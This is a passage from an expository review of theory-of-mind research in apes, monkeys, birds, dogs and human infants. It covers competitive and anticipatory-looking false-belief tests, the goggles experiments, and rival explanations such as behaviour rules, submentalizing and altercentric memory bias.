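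Apes also keep track of what others have seen when they aren't competing with them. *Theory of mind in animals* (Krupenye and Call, 2019) describes an experiment by MacLean and Hare that resembles the one with excited adults and one-year-olds. A person looked towards an object and acted surprised. Chimpanzees and bonobos were more likely to search for another cause of the surprise if the person had already seen the object.

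### Taking turns with a rival

Chimpanzees could still produce Hare's results by following a rule to avoid food in any place where a dominant has looked at it, without considering what the dominant knows. Kaminski and colleagues therefore designed a game in which what a rival had seen should matter only some of the time.

Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, sat on opposite sides of a table with three buckets. Both saw the experimenter put food in one bucket, but only the subject saw her put food in a second. The chimpanzees then took turns choosing, and neither could see the other's first choice. A subject that chose second could expect the bucket both had seen baited to be empty by then. A subject that chose first had no such reason to avoid that bucket, though one following a rule to avoid it would still do so.

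| Ten chimpanzees, twelve trials each | Food the rival had also seen | Food only the subject had seen | Empty bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chose first | 58 | 57 | 5 |
| Subject chose second | 43 | 62 | 15 |

Subjects that chose first showed no preference between the two pieces of food, which is evidence against the rule. Those that chose second favoured the food their rival hadn't seen. The effect is modest, but Kaminski and colleagues note that the subjects had to remember where both pieces were and resist taking the one their rival knew about.

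In a related game by Martin Schmelz and colleagues, the clue was a board tilted by the food underneath it. Chimpanzees that chose after an unseen rival tended to avoid the tilted board and take food from a hole the rival didn't know about. They may have worked out what the rival would infer from the tilt, or just expected the rival to choose as they would have.

Kaminski and colleagues turned their game into a false-belief test for eight chimpanzees. The subject and a rival chimpanzee both saw the experimenter put a piece of banana in one of three buckets. She then took it out and either put it back or moved it to another bucket, sometimes behind a screen that blocked the rival's view. The rival chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try for the banana or take a less attractive piece of apple that was always available.

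If the rival misses the banana being moved to another bucket, he will go to the wrong bucket and leave the banana behind. If he only misses it being taken out and put back in the same bucket, he will probably find it. Six-year-old children distinguished the two cases, trying for the better prize more often when the rival had missed a move. The chimpanzees tried for the banana more often whenever the rival's view had been blocked, and it made no difference whether the banana had changed places.

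So the chimpanzees took account of whether the rival had seen what happened, but not of where he would think the banana was. Since they coped with the rest of the game, the general demands of the task cannot fully explain their failure. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be unable to represent beliefs, may be too strongly drawn to the food's real location, or may lack the years of conversation that help children understand false beliefs. With only eight animals, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

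The three-year-olds who played this game ignored what their rival had seen and mostly chose the safe prize. Yet in other experiments, even two-year-olds give people information they have missed. Children can therefore have an ability that they don't show in this game, and chimpanzees may likewise understand false beliefs without showing it here.

*A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) describes another competitive test. A human competitor watched a reward being hidden, then either left or turned around while an experimenter switched the containers. The competitor then tried to reach the wrong one. Five-year-olds took the other container, but chimpanzees and bonobos did not. The apes sometimes glanced at the correct container before choosing, and in one version of the test, but not the second, they did this more often when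 the competitor was mistaken.

Krachun and colleagues suspected that competition could trigger quick responses that leave little time for working out what a rival believes. In their 2010 test, a helpful person always put a box holding a grape into a blue container and a box holding banana into a white one. While she was away, someone secretly switched the fruit. She would now put the box in the wrong container, but the chimpanzees showed no sign of expecting this. Only five chimpanzees took part, after an average of 25 training sessions to learn which fruit went where. Such long training may make an animal go by the fruit it can see rather than by what the person thinks is in the box.

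By then, apes had failed false-belief tests in cooperative, competitive and fairly neutral settings. Call and Tomasello (2008) had already concluded that chimpanzees understand goals and perceptions, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

### Films made for apes

The best-known evidence against that conclusion comes from Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They adapted the anticipatory-looking test that Southgate, Senju and Csibra had designed for toddlers, and recorded where apes looked during short films on a monitor. The apes made no choices and could not win food, though they could sip juice while they watched.

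Apes are unlikely to care about a puppet with a ball, so the researchers filmed fights between a man and "King Kong", a person in an ape costume. In the first film, King Kong hides in one of two haystacks, and the man looks for him. In the second, King Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes, and the man tries to get it back. None of the apes had seen anything like this, so they were unlikely to have learned what a person does in such a situation.

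Each ape first saw two films in which the man knew where to search. In the test film, he watched the first hiding, and then King Kong or the stone moved to the second place. As in the toddlers' films, he saw this move in version FB1 and missed it in FB2. In both versions, King Kong or the stone then disappeared from the scene. The man came back and walked or reached straight ahead, between the two places, and the film ended before he got to either.

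Forty apes watched the first film: 19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 7 orangutans. Thirty watched the second, 29 of them from the first group. Their first looks were:

| | To where the man thought it was | To the other place | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks, FB1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Haystacks, FB2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Boxes, FB1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Boxes, FB2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

In the first film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first where the man should search. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In the second film, 17 of 22 did, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in sixty. Among the 29 apes that saw both films, the preference across both films was statistically significant overall and in each version. The three species didn't differ noticeably.

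Unlike toddlers in several experiments, the apes did well in both versions, so they weren't just looking at the object's last location. They also can't have succeeded just by expecting an ignorant man to look in the wrong place. That expectation wouldn't have favored either place, because both were wrong once King Kong or the stone was gone.

Krupenye and colleagues credit the dramatic plots with keeping the apes' attention. Krupenye and Call add that food was central to every false-belief test that apes had failed. An ape looking at food has to control itself as well as think about someone else. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because chimpanzees took account of a rival's ignorance even when competing for food.

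Kampis and colleagues found that the original films for the looking test did not reliably get toddlers to predict anything, even when the woman knew where the ball was. The apes saw different films, so this finding does not invalidate their result. But only one of the two ape films gave a significant result on its own, and a quarter of the apes didn't look at either place. The man also never had a true belief in the test films.

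Researchers in the same group have since tried to rule out simpler explanations. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the films without living agents, and Kano and colleagues (2019) used a looking test that drew on the apes' own experience. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that apes could pass any test of this design by using the rule that agents search for an object where they last saw it.

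### Helping a mistaken person

In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested whether apes would act on what a person believes. They gave 34 apes the test in which toddlers had helped an adult with two locked boxes. An assistant moved a man's object from one box to the other, either while the man watched or while he was away. The man then tugged at the empty box and pushed both boxes towards the ape, which had learned how to unlock them. The ape got a grape whichever box it opened, so it had nothing to gain from choosing one over the other.

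On average, apes unlocked the box with the object in it on 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move and 53.1% when he had watched it. When he had missed it, they may have understood that he wanted the object and was looking in the wrong place.

As with the toddlers, the apes might only have inferred from the man's ignorance that he was looking for the object. Buttelmann and colleagues tested this with 29 of the same apes. In a new version, the man handed the object to the assistant before leaving, so he had no particular belief about where it was when he came back and tugged at the empty box. The apes chose the box with the object half the time, compared with 72% in a repeat of the false-belief version.

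This control improves on the toddler studies, but the two versions also differed in what the man showed interest in. In the false-belief version, he watched the object go into the box and drew attention to it there before he left. In the other version, he leaned over the empty box and talked about it. An ape could have concluded that he wanted the object in the first version and perhaps only wanted the box open in the second, without working out where he believed the object was.

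The first experiment doesn't have this problem, since the man put the object in the box himself in both conditions, but the apes could have relied on his ignorance. Each experiment leaves open an explanation that the other makes less likely. A defender of belief attribution can reply that it explains both results, whereas a critic needs a separate explanation for each.

The apes chose at random when the man had watched the move, which is also odd. If they understood that he knew the box was empty, they should have opened it for him. Horschler and colleagues think this casts doubt on what the apes understood. Buttelmann and colleagues answer that it may be hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box, and that 16-month-old infants had shown the same pattern.

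The helping and looking experiments support each other less than two independent studies would, because twenty of the apes took part in both and two researchers, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, worked on both. Researchers need to give the helping test to other groups of apes to learn how general the result is.

### Monkeys and a moving lemon

Monkeys can track what people know, but they usually seem to have no expectation about what a mistaken person will do. In 2011, Marticorena and colleagues showed free-ranging rhesus macaques a scene based on Onishi and Baillargeon's test for infants. The monkeys looked longer when a person who knew where an object was searched in the wrong place. When she had a false belief about its location, they looked equally long wherever she searched, so they apparently made no prediction. If they had expected her to search where the object really was, as a typical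 three-year-old would, they would have been surprised to see her search its old location.

Martin and Santos's theory of awareness relations explains this by supposing that monkeys represent a link between a person and an object, which breaks when the object moves without the person seeing it. Horschler and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that the link should break even if the object returns to the same place. A man watched a plastic lemon slide into one of two boxes, then raised a screen that blocked his view. Either the lemon slid out and straight back in, or the box flipped open and shut while the lemon stayed still. The man then lowered the screen and reached into one of the boxes.

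The first experiment had 144 monkeys. The second had 199, with an apple instead of a lemon and the movements in the opposite directions. Average looking times were:

| | He reached into the wrong box | He reached into the right box |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fruit moved | 3.54 seconds | 3.64 seconds |
| First experiment, only the box moved | 3.19 seconds | 2.32 seconds |
| Second experiment, fruit moved | 3.63 seconds | 3.62 seconds |
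| Second experiment, only the box moved | 3.65 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

When only the box had moved, monkeys looked longer at the wrong reach, so they expected the man to find the fruit. When the fruit had moved, they seemed to have no expectation, although it was back where he had last seen it. The difference between the two conditions was statistically reliable only in the second, larger experiment. Something moved behind the man's screen in both conditions, so distraction or forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference.

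A monkey that represented the man's belief would have expected him to reach into the right box, and so would one that tracked where he last encountered the fruit. The results are therefore evidence that these monkeys attribute neither beliefs nor registrations to others. Horschler and colleagues think they also count against the view that monkeys attribute knowledge, because the man still knew where the fruit was.

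That last step depends on what counts as knowledge. The man was right, but only because the fruit happened to come back. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, and many of them deny that a person who is right by luck has knowledge. For Phillips and colleagues, one sign that an animal attributes knowledge is that it doesn't treat lucky guesses as knowledge, so their theory can accommodate the result too.

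Kaminski's chimpanzees had behaved like these monkeys. When the banana went out and back without the rival seeing it, they acted as though the rival no longer knew where it was. The apes that watched Krupenye's films, by contrast, seemed to predict what a mistaken man would do. The films may have let apes show an ability that the demands of Kaminski's game hid, or the evidence from where the apes looked may be weaker than it appears. Horschler and colleagues propose giving apes a version of the moving-fruit test, which could help decide between these explanations.

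The positive finding about knowledge also holds for Barbary macaques. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested whether 40 Barbary and 60 rhesus macaques follow a person's gaze and expect people to act according to their knowledge and goals. Both species did about equally well, even though Barbary macaques are much more tolerant of one another. This makes it less likely that the ability serves only to outwit rivals.

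Schwob and colleagues wrote that they left out false belief because there was no evidence that macaques understand it. Yet Hayashi and colleagues had reported in 2020 that macaques in an anticipatory-looking test favoured the place where a mistaken agent would act. The preference disappeared when the researchers silenced neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This helps to identify where the preference comes from, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys represented a belief or only where the agent had last seen something. Even the second possibility would be hard to reconcile with the lemon experiments.

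### Birds and dogs

Ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores, so they have good reason to notice who is watching. Krupenye and Call describe an experiment by Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues (2016) in which ravens stored food next to a room with a peephole. They could always hear a competitor behind the peephole but never see it. They stored more food when the peephole was closed than when it was open. Since no competitor was in view, the ravens can't have been reacting to where one was looking. They seem to have inferred whether another bird could see them, which falls far short of attributing a false belief.

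Eurasian jays may keep track of what a partner wants, an ability that a false-belief test would miss. Males feed females during the mating season, and birds that have eaten a lot of one kind of larva come to prefer another. In an experiment by Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues, a male that had watched his partner eat one kind tended to give her more of the other. Males that hadn't seen her eat did not adjust, so they could not work out what she wanted just from her behaviour during sharing. When the male had filled up on a different food than she had, his choices fell between her preference and his own, as though his own appetite interfered.

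Dogs are worth testing because they follow human pointing better than apes do. Guran, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating belief understanding in children in a nonverbal ambiguous displacement and communication*, gave five- and six-year-olds a test that their team had earlier used with pet dogs. A hider put a reward in one of two buckets and later moved it to the other. A communicator who had always given honest hints either watched the move or missed it, then recommended the empty bucket in a language the participant didn't know. Unlike the participants in Call and Tomasello's game, the children and dogs had seen the move, so they knew where the reward was.

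| Share who chose the empty bucket | The communicator had missed the move | She had seen the move |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 34% of 35 | 45% of 33 |
| Dogs | 48% of 58 | 29% of 62 |

Children ignored the mistaken communicator more often than expected by chance, as they would if they understood her mistake. But a child who remembered where the sticker was and paid no attention to her would make the same choice. The children's answers didn't differ reliably between the two conditions or correlate reliably with their scores on two spoken false-belief tests. So the game is not yet a convincing measure of false-belief understanding, even in children old enough to have it.

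The dogs followed the bad advice more often when the communicator had missed the move, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from an animal that understands false beliefs. Terriers were an exception. Guran and colleagues suggest that dogs may forgive an honest mistake and distrust someone who must know better. If so, the dogs were sensitive to what the communicator had seen, and the supposedly correct choice was the wrong measure. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the species was weak. An experiment that varied how reliable the communicator had been beforehand could test this explanation.

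### Bonobos that point

Bonobos rarely have a reason to point for one another, but those that live with people often learn to point to get food. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed more often to hidden food when a human partner hadn't seen where it was. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can recognise a partner's ignorance and communicate accordingly, much as two-year-olds do in O'Neill's experiments.

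Tauzin (2025) objected in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that the bonobos' training could explain the difference. During practice, the partner watched the hiding and then gave the bonobos the food even if they didn't point. The test trials with a knowledgeable partner were almost identical, so the bonobos may have kept doing what had worked. When a screen blocked the partner's view, they got the food only a third of the time if they didn't point. They could have learned from this, or from earlier dealings with people, that pointing helps them get food in that situation.

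Tauzin appeals to Dennett's requirement that a test of mindreading be new to the animal, so that the animal can't rely on previously rewarded responses. In experiments by Tauzin and colleagues, whose samples were considerably larger than three, apes and infants both changed how they pointed, without any practice, to make clear which object they meant. Only the infants used this to give better information to partners who were ignorant or mistaken.

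The design leaves open the possibility that the bonobos learned in this way, but that doesn't show that they did. Their first trials with an ignorant partner would be informative, because rewards in that condition could not yet have taught them anything. Practice with a knowledgeable partner, however, could still have discouraged them from pointing when the partner was knowledgeable. A stronger test would make the partner ignorant in a way new to the bonobos, for example by having her leave the room instead of sitting behind a screen.

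Testing three bonobos can show that some bonobos have an ability, if the explanation is right, but not how common it is. Tauzin's negative result doesn't rule out the ability, because apes may know that a partner is ignorant and still not think of pointing more precisely. Krupenye and Call also cite experiments in the wild, without food rewards from people, in which Catherine Crockford and colleagues found that chimpanzees were more likely to alert groupmates to a snake if those groupmates didn't appear to know about it.

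## Explaining nonverbal success without belief

Tauzin suspected that the pointing bonobos had learned what gets them food and weren't thinking about what their partner knew. Similar doubts apply to almost every nonverbal test. An infant or an ape that correctly predicts what a mistaken person will do may be following a rule about how people behave, or its own attention and memory may happen to lead it to the right answer.

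### The logical problem

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues are the best-known defenders of the first possibility. Philosophers call the difficulty they raised the logical problem, and it runs like this:

1. Nobody perceives mental states directly. An observer that attributes one to Sally must infer it from visible cues, for example that she is facing the basket with nothing in the way.
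2. The attributed state helps the observer predict what Sally will do only if the observer connects it with an action, such as going to the basket.
3. An observer could connect the cue directly with the action and leave out the mental state.
4. The two observers will make the same prediction whenever the cue is present.
5. A correct prediction therefore can't show which kind of observer made it.

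An infant or an ape could pass most of the nonverbal false-belief tests without attributing beliefs to anyone, by following the rule Ruffman and Perner suggested, that people look for things where they last saw them.

The argument is about what experiments can show, and it gives no positive reason to think that animals follow rules. Its third step assumes that an observer has somehow acquired the right rule. Defenders of mindreading reply that the observer would need a great many rules. Dogs, for instance, respond to several signs that a person can see something. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) lists experiments in which dogs distinguished open eyes from closed ones, a person facing a target from one facing away, a clear view from a blocked one, and light from darkness.

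Suppose a dog uses these four signs to decide whether to steal food, whether to follow someone's gaze and whose advice to take. If it has a separate rule linking each sign to each decision, it needs 4 × 3 = 12 connections. If all four signs lead it to attribute the same state ("she can see it"), and that state guides all three decisions, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7. A dog that attributes the state could also use a fifth sign for all three decisions once it had learned what the sign meant, while a dog with separate rules would have to learn three new ones.

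Positing a state in the middle does simplify the explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter. Heyes points out in *False belief in infancy* (2014) that there are several kinds of simplicity and no agreed way to weigh them. For example, an explanation that mentions beliefs may be easier to use, while one that doesn't may fit better with how psychologists explain other behaviour. The state in the middle also need not be mental. A dog could group all four signs under "nothing blocks her view of the food", which describes the position and condition of her eyes rather than any experience.

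### Learning from one's own blindfold

In 1998, Heyes proposed an experiment to address this problem, building on an idea from a 1975 dissertation by M. S. Novey. The experiment became known as the goggles test. In her version for infants, a child plays with two visors that differ on the outside only in color. When she puts them on, she learns that she can see through the red one but not the blue one. She doesn't see anyone else wear them until an actor wears one during a false-belief test like Onishi and Baillargeon's.

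The child has had no chance to learn how people in blue visors behave, so she can't have a rule that connects the colour with an action. If she expects the actor in the blue visor to miss what happens, she must be drawing on her own experience.

Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tried a simpler version in 2008. They gave 18-month-olds ordinary blindfolds or trick ones that looked opaque but let the wearer see through them. Infants who had worn the trick kind were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze to a toy.

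In 2011 Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues used the same idea in a false-belief test, also with 18-month-olds. Each infant first experienced either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked the same. All the infants then watched the same kind of film that Southgate had used with toddlers. A puppet put a toy in the left box, the woman behind the panel put on a similar-looking blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. After she removed the blindfold and the windows lit up, infants who had experienced the opaque blindfold looked first and longest at the left box, as though they expected her to reach there. Infants who had experienced the trick blindfold showed no preference.

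Both groups saw the same film, so a habit of looking at a toy's last location can't explain the difference between them. But Heyes, who calls the study very promising, raises two problems. First, infants who had been unable to see through a blindfold might have found it more distracting, and so missed the removal of the toy. They would then have looked at the left box because they themselves thought the toy was there. Second, the experimenters sometimes held the blindfolds some distance from the infants' faces, so infants could have recognised thick and thin cloth from home, where they may have seen how people behave behind each.

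Senju's result also needs a large replication of its own, because Southgate's original films turned out not to get toddlers to predict anything reliably.

### Barriers for apes and dogs

Chimpanzees had mixed results on the first goggles tests. They didn't beg more from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through than from one whose visor was opaque. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, ran one test of gaze following and one of competition for food. The chimpanzees followed a masked person's gaze equally often whether or not they had been able to see through the mask themselves. But when they could steal food from boxes, they preferred the one whose lid they knew the person couldn't see through, although both lids looked opaque from their own side. As in Hare's experiments, they seem to have used what they knew when competing for food.

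In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with the King Kong films in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*. They randomly assigned 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to two groups and gave each group about five minutes with a white cloth barrier on wheels. An experimenter held food and other objects beside the barrier and then behind it. One group's barrier was opaque, and the other's was mesh that apes could see through up close, but the two looked identical from a distance.

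After a short reminder the next day, all the apes watched the same version of the film with the two boxes. After the object is first hidden, the man hurries behind a barrier like the one the apes know, instead of leaving. His legs remain visible. King Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

Kano and colleagues scored each ape's looking time as

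(time on the first box − time on the second box) / (time on both boxes)

where the first box is the one the man saw King Kong use. An ape that looks at the first box for three seconds and the second for one scores 0.5, and an ape with no preference scores 0. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the first box, while those that had seen through it showed no reliable preference. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Apes in both groups had watched the object's movements equally closely, which answers Heyes's worry about distraction.

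The experiment is clever, but its result is not strong. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and their first looks did not differ between the groups. The researchers had planned to test each ape with two barriers, but they dropped the results for a black one because it frightened a chimpanzee and its mesh version was hard to see through. Kano and colleagues compare their finding with earlier findings that ravens and scrub jays draw on their own experience of looking through peepholes or stealing from others when they protect their food stores.

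Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel, one containing a clear screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs first explored the tunnels, and later stood where they could see the tunnels but not the screens. To test whether the dogs remembered which tunnel had the clear screen, an experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the tunnel with the clear screen.

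The dogs did not apply this knowledge to the experimenter. When she looked down a tunnel towards a bucket at the far end, they followed her gaze equally often whether or not she could see the bucket. In the second experiment, she forbade 60 other dogs to take food from the end of either tunnel, then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. The dogs were slower to take food when she was behind the curtain than when she had left the room, but they didn't choose the food she couldn't see.

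We would expect this pattern from an animal that relies on familiar signs, such as open eyes or a lit room. But the dogs also had little reason to choose carefully, since nobody punished them for taking the visible food and they usually ate both pieces. In the first experiment, the experimenter had placed the buckets herself, so the dogs may have thought she was telling them about a bucket she knew was there. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with the screens in plain view, to find out whether dogs care at all about what the experimenter can see in this setting.

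### The objection that survives

Success on a goggles test can't be explained by a rule that connects a particular visible cue with what people do next, but it could be explained by a more abstract rule. An ape may learn from its own experience that the mesh barrier leaves a line of sight open and the cloth one blocks it. It can then apply its existing knowledge that others search for things in the last place to which they had an open line of sight. Such an ape would pass without attributing any experience of seeing to the man.

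Meltzoff and Brooks have a partial answer. The cloth only blocks something for a creature that is trying to look through it, so what the subject learns about the barrier differs from an ordinary physical fact like its weight. The subject also learns this about itself and applies it to someone else. Kano and colleagues cite a separate experiment by the philosopher Robert Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to people they saw in a mirror. A mirror lets someone see a thing without facing it, so using one helps to separate seeing from the direction of gaze.

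By this point the two sides are close. If an observer tracks other individuals' open lines of sight, learns about new obstacles from its own experience and remembers what each individual could last see, it has most of what Butterfill and Apperly mean by encountering and registration. A critic can still refuse to call this mindreading, but it is much more flexible than the rules that made the logical problem seem damaging.

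### Novelty and distraction

Heyes thinks that many results don't require even behaviour rules, which are at least about people, because general processes of attention and memory could produce those results. She calls this submentalizing.

Heyes explains how long the infants looked in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment by how new the woman's reach seemed to them. Before the test, she reached towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one, so a reach towards yellow was new, and infants look longer at new things. If the toy then moved to the yellow box while the woman was present, the infants had just seen a movement towards yellow, so her later reach in that direction seemed less new. If the toy moved in her absence, they saw the same movement, but the woman suddenly reappeared straight afterwards. Heyes suggests that this surprise disrupted their memory of the toy's movement,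 so the reach towards yellow still seemed new.

Psychologists call this kind of disruption retroactive interference, and they have found it in pigeons, monkeys, infants and adults. On this account, the infants' looking depended on the shapes, colours and movements they saw and how well they remembered them, so they didn't need to think about what the woman had seen.

The novelty account does not easily explain why the infants looked longer at the green reach when the woman had watched the toy move. They had seen three reaches towards green, so one movement towards yellow might cancel their preference for looking at the yellow reach, but it should not reverse that preference unless the latest movement counts for much more than earlier ones. Heyes herself calls it a tie between the novelty and belief explanations. Each has one central idea and needs extra assumptions to fit the details of each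 experiment.

Heyes argues that such processes don't count as an infant's early theory of mind just because they produce the right expectations. By that standard, any animal that loses interest in a repeated event and regains interest when a new one occurs would have a theory of mind too. She proposes testing whether infants or apes respond in the same way when plain shapes replace the people. If they do, nothing specific to people explains the response.

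In 2017 she applied her idea to the film in which King Kong hides a stone. The man wears a bright green shirt. When the shirt came back into view, it may have reminded the apes of the box that held the stone when they last saw the shirt, and so drawn their eyes there. Krupenye and colleagues then made a version of the film with a green semicircle for the man and a grey triangle for King Kong. Forty-three apes watched the stone move between the boxes while the semicircle was present or absent. Their first looks, next to those from the original film, were:

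| | To the box that held the stone when the man or semicircle left | To the other box | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and King Kong | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Semicircle and triangle | 14 | 8 | 21 |

The apes watched the shapes closely but showed no significant preference afterwards. Krupenye and colleagues conclude that such reminders can't explain the original result. That is too strong, because 14 of 22 in the control isn't very different from 17 of 22 in the original. If both films drew the apes' eyes to the first box equally strongly, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Their conclusion is better supported by the fact that only about half the apes looked at either box in the control, compared with almost three-quarters in the original. Apes seem less inclined to anticipate what a semicircle will do, though they may also have found it dull.

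The barrier experiment is a more convincing answer to Heyes. Both groups of apes saw the same man in the same film, so any reminder in the film should have affected both groups alike. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not rule out explanations based on behaviour rules.

### Remembering what someone else saw

Victoria Southgate's altercentric theory, published in 2020, is another explanation that doesn't require infants to represent anyone's belief. It addresses the puzzle of how infants with so little self-control could set aside what they know. Southgate suggests that young infants have nothing to set aside, because they remember the object as being where the other person saw it.

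The theory runs as follows:

1. A young infant can't crawl about and choose what to investigate, so it helps to learn about whatever adults are attending to.
2. Infants therefore remember events better if they saw them together with someone else than if they saw them alone. They also lack a clear sense of themselves, which might otherwise strengthen the memory of what they alone have seen.
3. Suppose that Sally and the infant both see the marble go into the basket, and only the infant sees it move to the box. The first memory wins, and the infant thinks the marble is in the basket.
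4. The infant expects Sally to go to the basket because that is where the infant thinks the marble is.

If this is right, an infant predicts a mistaken person's action by sharing the mistake. The theory also implies that this error should fade as infants become mobile and develop a sense of self. Many infants first recognise themselves in a mirror at around 18 months.

Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested the third step with 351 infants. In their animations, a conveyor belt carries a ball behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then drops to reveal nothing, and infants should look longer if they expected the ball to be there. When nobody was in the film, eight-month-olds looked longer when the second screen was empty, so they remembered where the ball had gone. When a woman watched the first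 move and a curtain then hid her, they looked longer when the first screen was empty. Another 32 infants then saw the same films, and Manea and colleagues report the two groups together.

Distraction is an unlikely explanation. Infants watched the ball for about 82% of its second move whether or not the woman had been there earlier. She also never came back, so her return can't have disrupted their memory the way Heyes suggests.

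Another result did not fit the prediction that infants would remember the last location especially well. When the woman watched both moves, or only the last one, eight-month-olds had no clear expectation about where the ball was. In an exploratory analysis, Manea and colleagues found that infants who had divided their attention between the woman and the ball did remember the last location, while those who had watched mainly the ball did not. This finding needs to be tested in a new sample.

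By 12 months, infants no longer made the error. They showed no expectation either way if the woman had seen only the first move, and they remembered the ball's last location if she had seen only the second.

Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, looked for the same error by measuring pupil size. They showed 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds an object that rolled into one hiding place and then into another. A curtain hid the second move from a watching character. The object then came out of one of the two places. Nine-month-olds seemed more surprised (their pupils widened more) when it came out of the second place, where it really was. At 18 months the difference was briefly reversed, and infants also looked ahead to the correct place.

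Two laboratories have found the error with different methods, and both found that older infants no longer make it. These results are good support for the first three steps of the theory. The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. In a second set of films, Tebbe and colleagues had the character reach for the object. Nine-month-olds showed no sign of expecting a mistaken character to reach for the wrong place, and their memory errors did not predict how they responded to the reach. Eighteen-month-olds expected the character to reach for the object's real location whatever the character had seen. Tebbe and colleagues now think that the bias may help infants learn from others without helping them predict what others do.

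The theory also may not fit the ages of some of the children tested. The infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment were 15 months old, and Southgate's toddlers were about 25 months. If infants stop misremembering at around a year, the theory can't explain either result. It applies best to the seven-month-olds Kovács tested.

Another person's belief may still influence older infants without replacing their own memory. Manea and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds searched a box longer when someone else had reason to think a ball was still inside.

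### Adults and apes

Researchers have often assumed that adults also track other people's beliefs automatically. Speiger, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence that altercentric biases in a continuous false belief task*, tested this with 113 adults in one study and 157 in another. In their films, an animal or a child buries an object, and the wind blows it to a new place while that character watches or looks away. After a distracting puzzle, participants click where the object is. An altercentric bias would pull their clicks towards the spot where the mistaken character thinks it is.

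The bias appeared only in people who had first answered questions about where the character would search and had started with the false-belief films. Adults evidently take in a bystander's belief only when something makes it seem relevant. Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann (2023) also reached a negative conclusion in *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*.

A related idea is that apes simulate beliefs. *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind* (Samuel, Lurz and colleagues) describes the usual view, on which people represent someone's belief through a detached process, as a view of the world that they don't share. An observer that simulates would instead briefly treat the stone as though it were in the first box and work out what to do on that basis. *Do Chimpanzees Predict Others' Behavior by Simulating Their Beliefs?* (Lurz, Krachun and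 colleagues, 2022) considers this as an alternative to models on which apes metarepresent what others believe or perceive. An ape watching Krupenye's films would look at the same box whether it simulated the belief or metarepresented it. But simulation might affect the ape's own search for the stone, much as the altercentric bias affects an infant's memory.

### Evidence from the brain

If infants and apes pass nonverbal tests in one of these ways, they should be using different processes from those children use to answer questions about Sally. Speiger and colleagues cite 2017 and 2020 studies by Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and others, which found that verbal and nonverbal success are associated with different brain networks. Children who pass one kind of test also do not necessarily pass the other, and the two abilities develop at different ages.

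This supports Apperly and Butterfill's proposal of two systems over the view that a single system handles all mindreading from infancy. It doesn't show what the nonverbal system tracks, because registrations, behaviour rules and memory biases could all depend on a separate network. A defender of the single-system view can also point out that a verbal test requires language and self-control, which have their own networks.

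The finding also depends on how reliable the nonverbal measure is. Such research has mostly relied on where children look before someone acts, and Kaltefleiter and colleagues could not reproduce Grosse Wiesmann's result with that method.

### Five explanations of one scene

The table below applies five explanations to one scene. Sally comes to fetch her marble while an observer who knows it is in the box watches her. Each cell shows where the observer should expect Sally to look. In the first two versions of the scene, Sally had put the marble in the basket. The behaviour rule is the abstract one, that people search for a thing where they last had an open line of sight to it. Asterisks mark predictions in the same column that no current nonverbal test of such a scene can tell apart.

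| What guides the observer | True belief: Sally watched Anne move the marble to the box | False belief: Anne moved it while Sally was away | Ignorance: Anne hid it in the box before Sally first arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally's belief | Box* | Basket* | No prediction* |
| Where Sally registers the marble | Box* | Basket* | No prediction* |
| The behaviour rule | Box* | Basket* | No prediction* |
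| What Sally is aware of | Box* | No prediction | No prediction* |
| The observer's own biased memory | Box* | Basket | Box |

Researchers can use the false-belief version of a task to distinguish the awareness-relations explanation from the others. Rhesus macaques made no prediction in a false-belief scene, whereas the apes that watched Krupenye's films did. The same version can also distinguish the memory-bias explanation if researchers test the infant's own memory, as Manea and Tebbe did.

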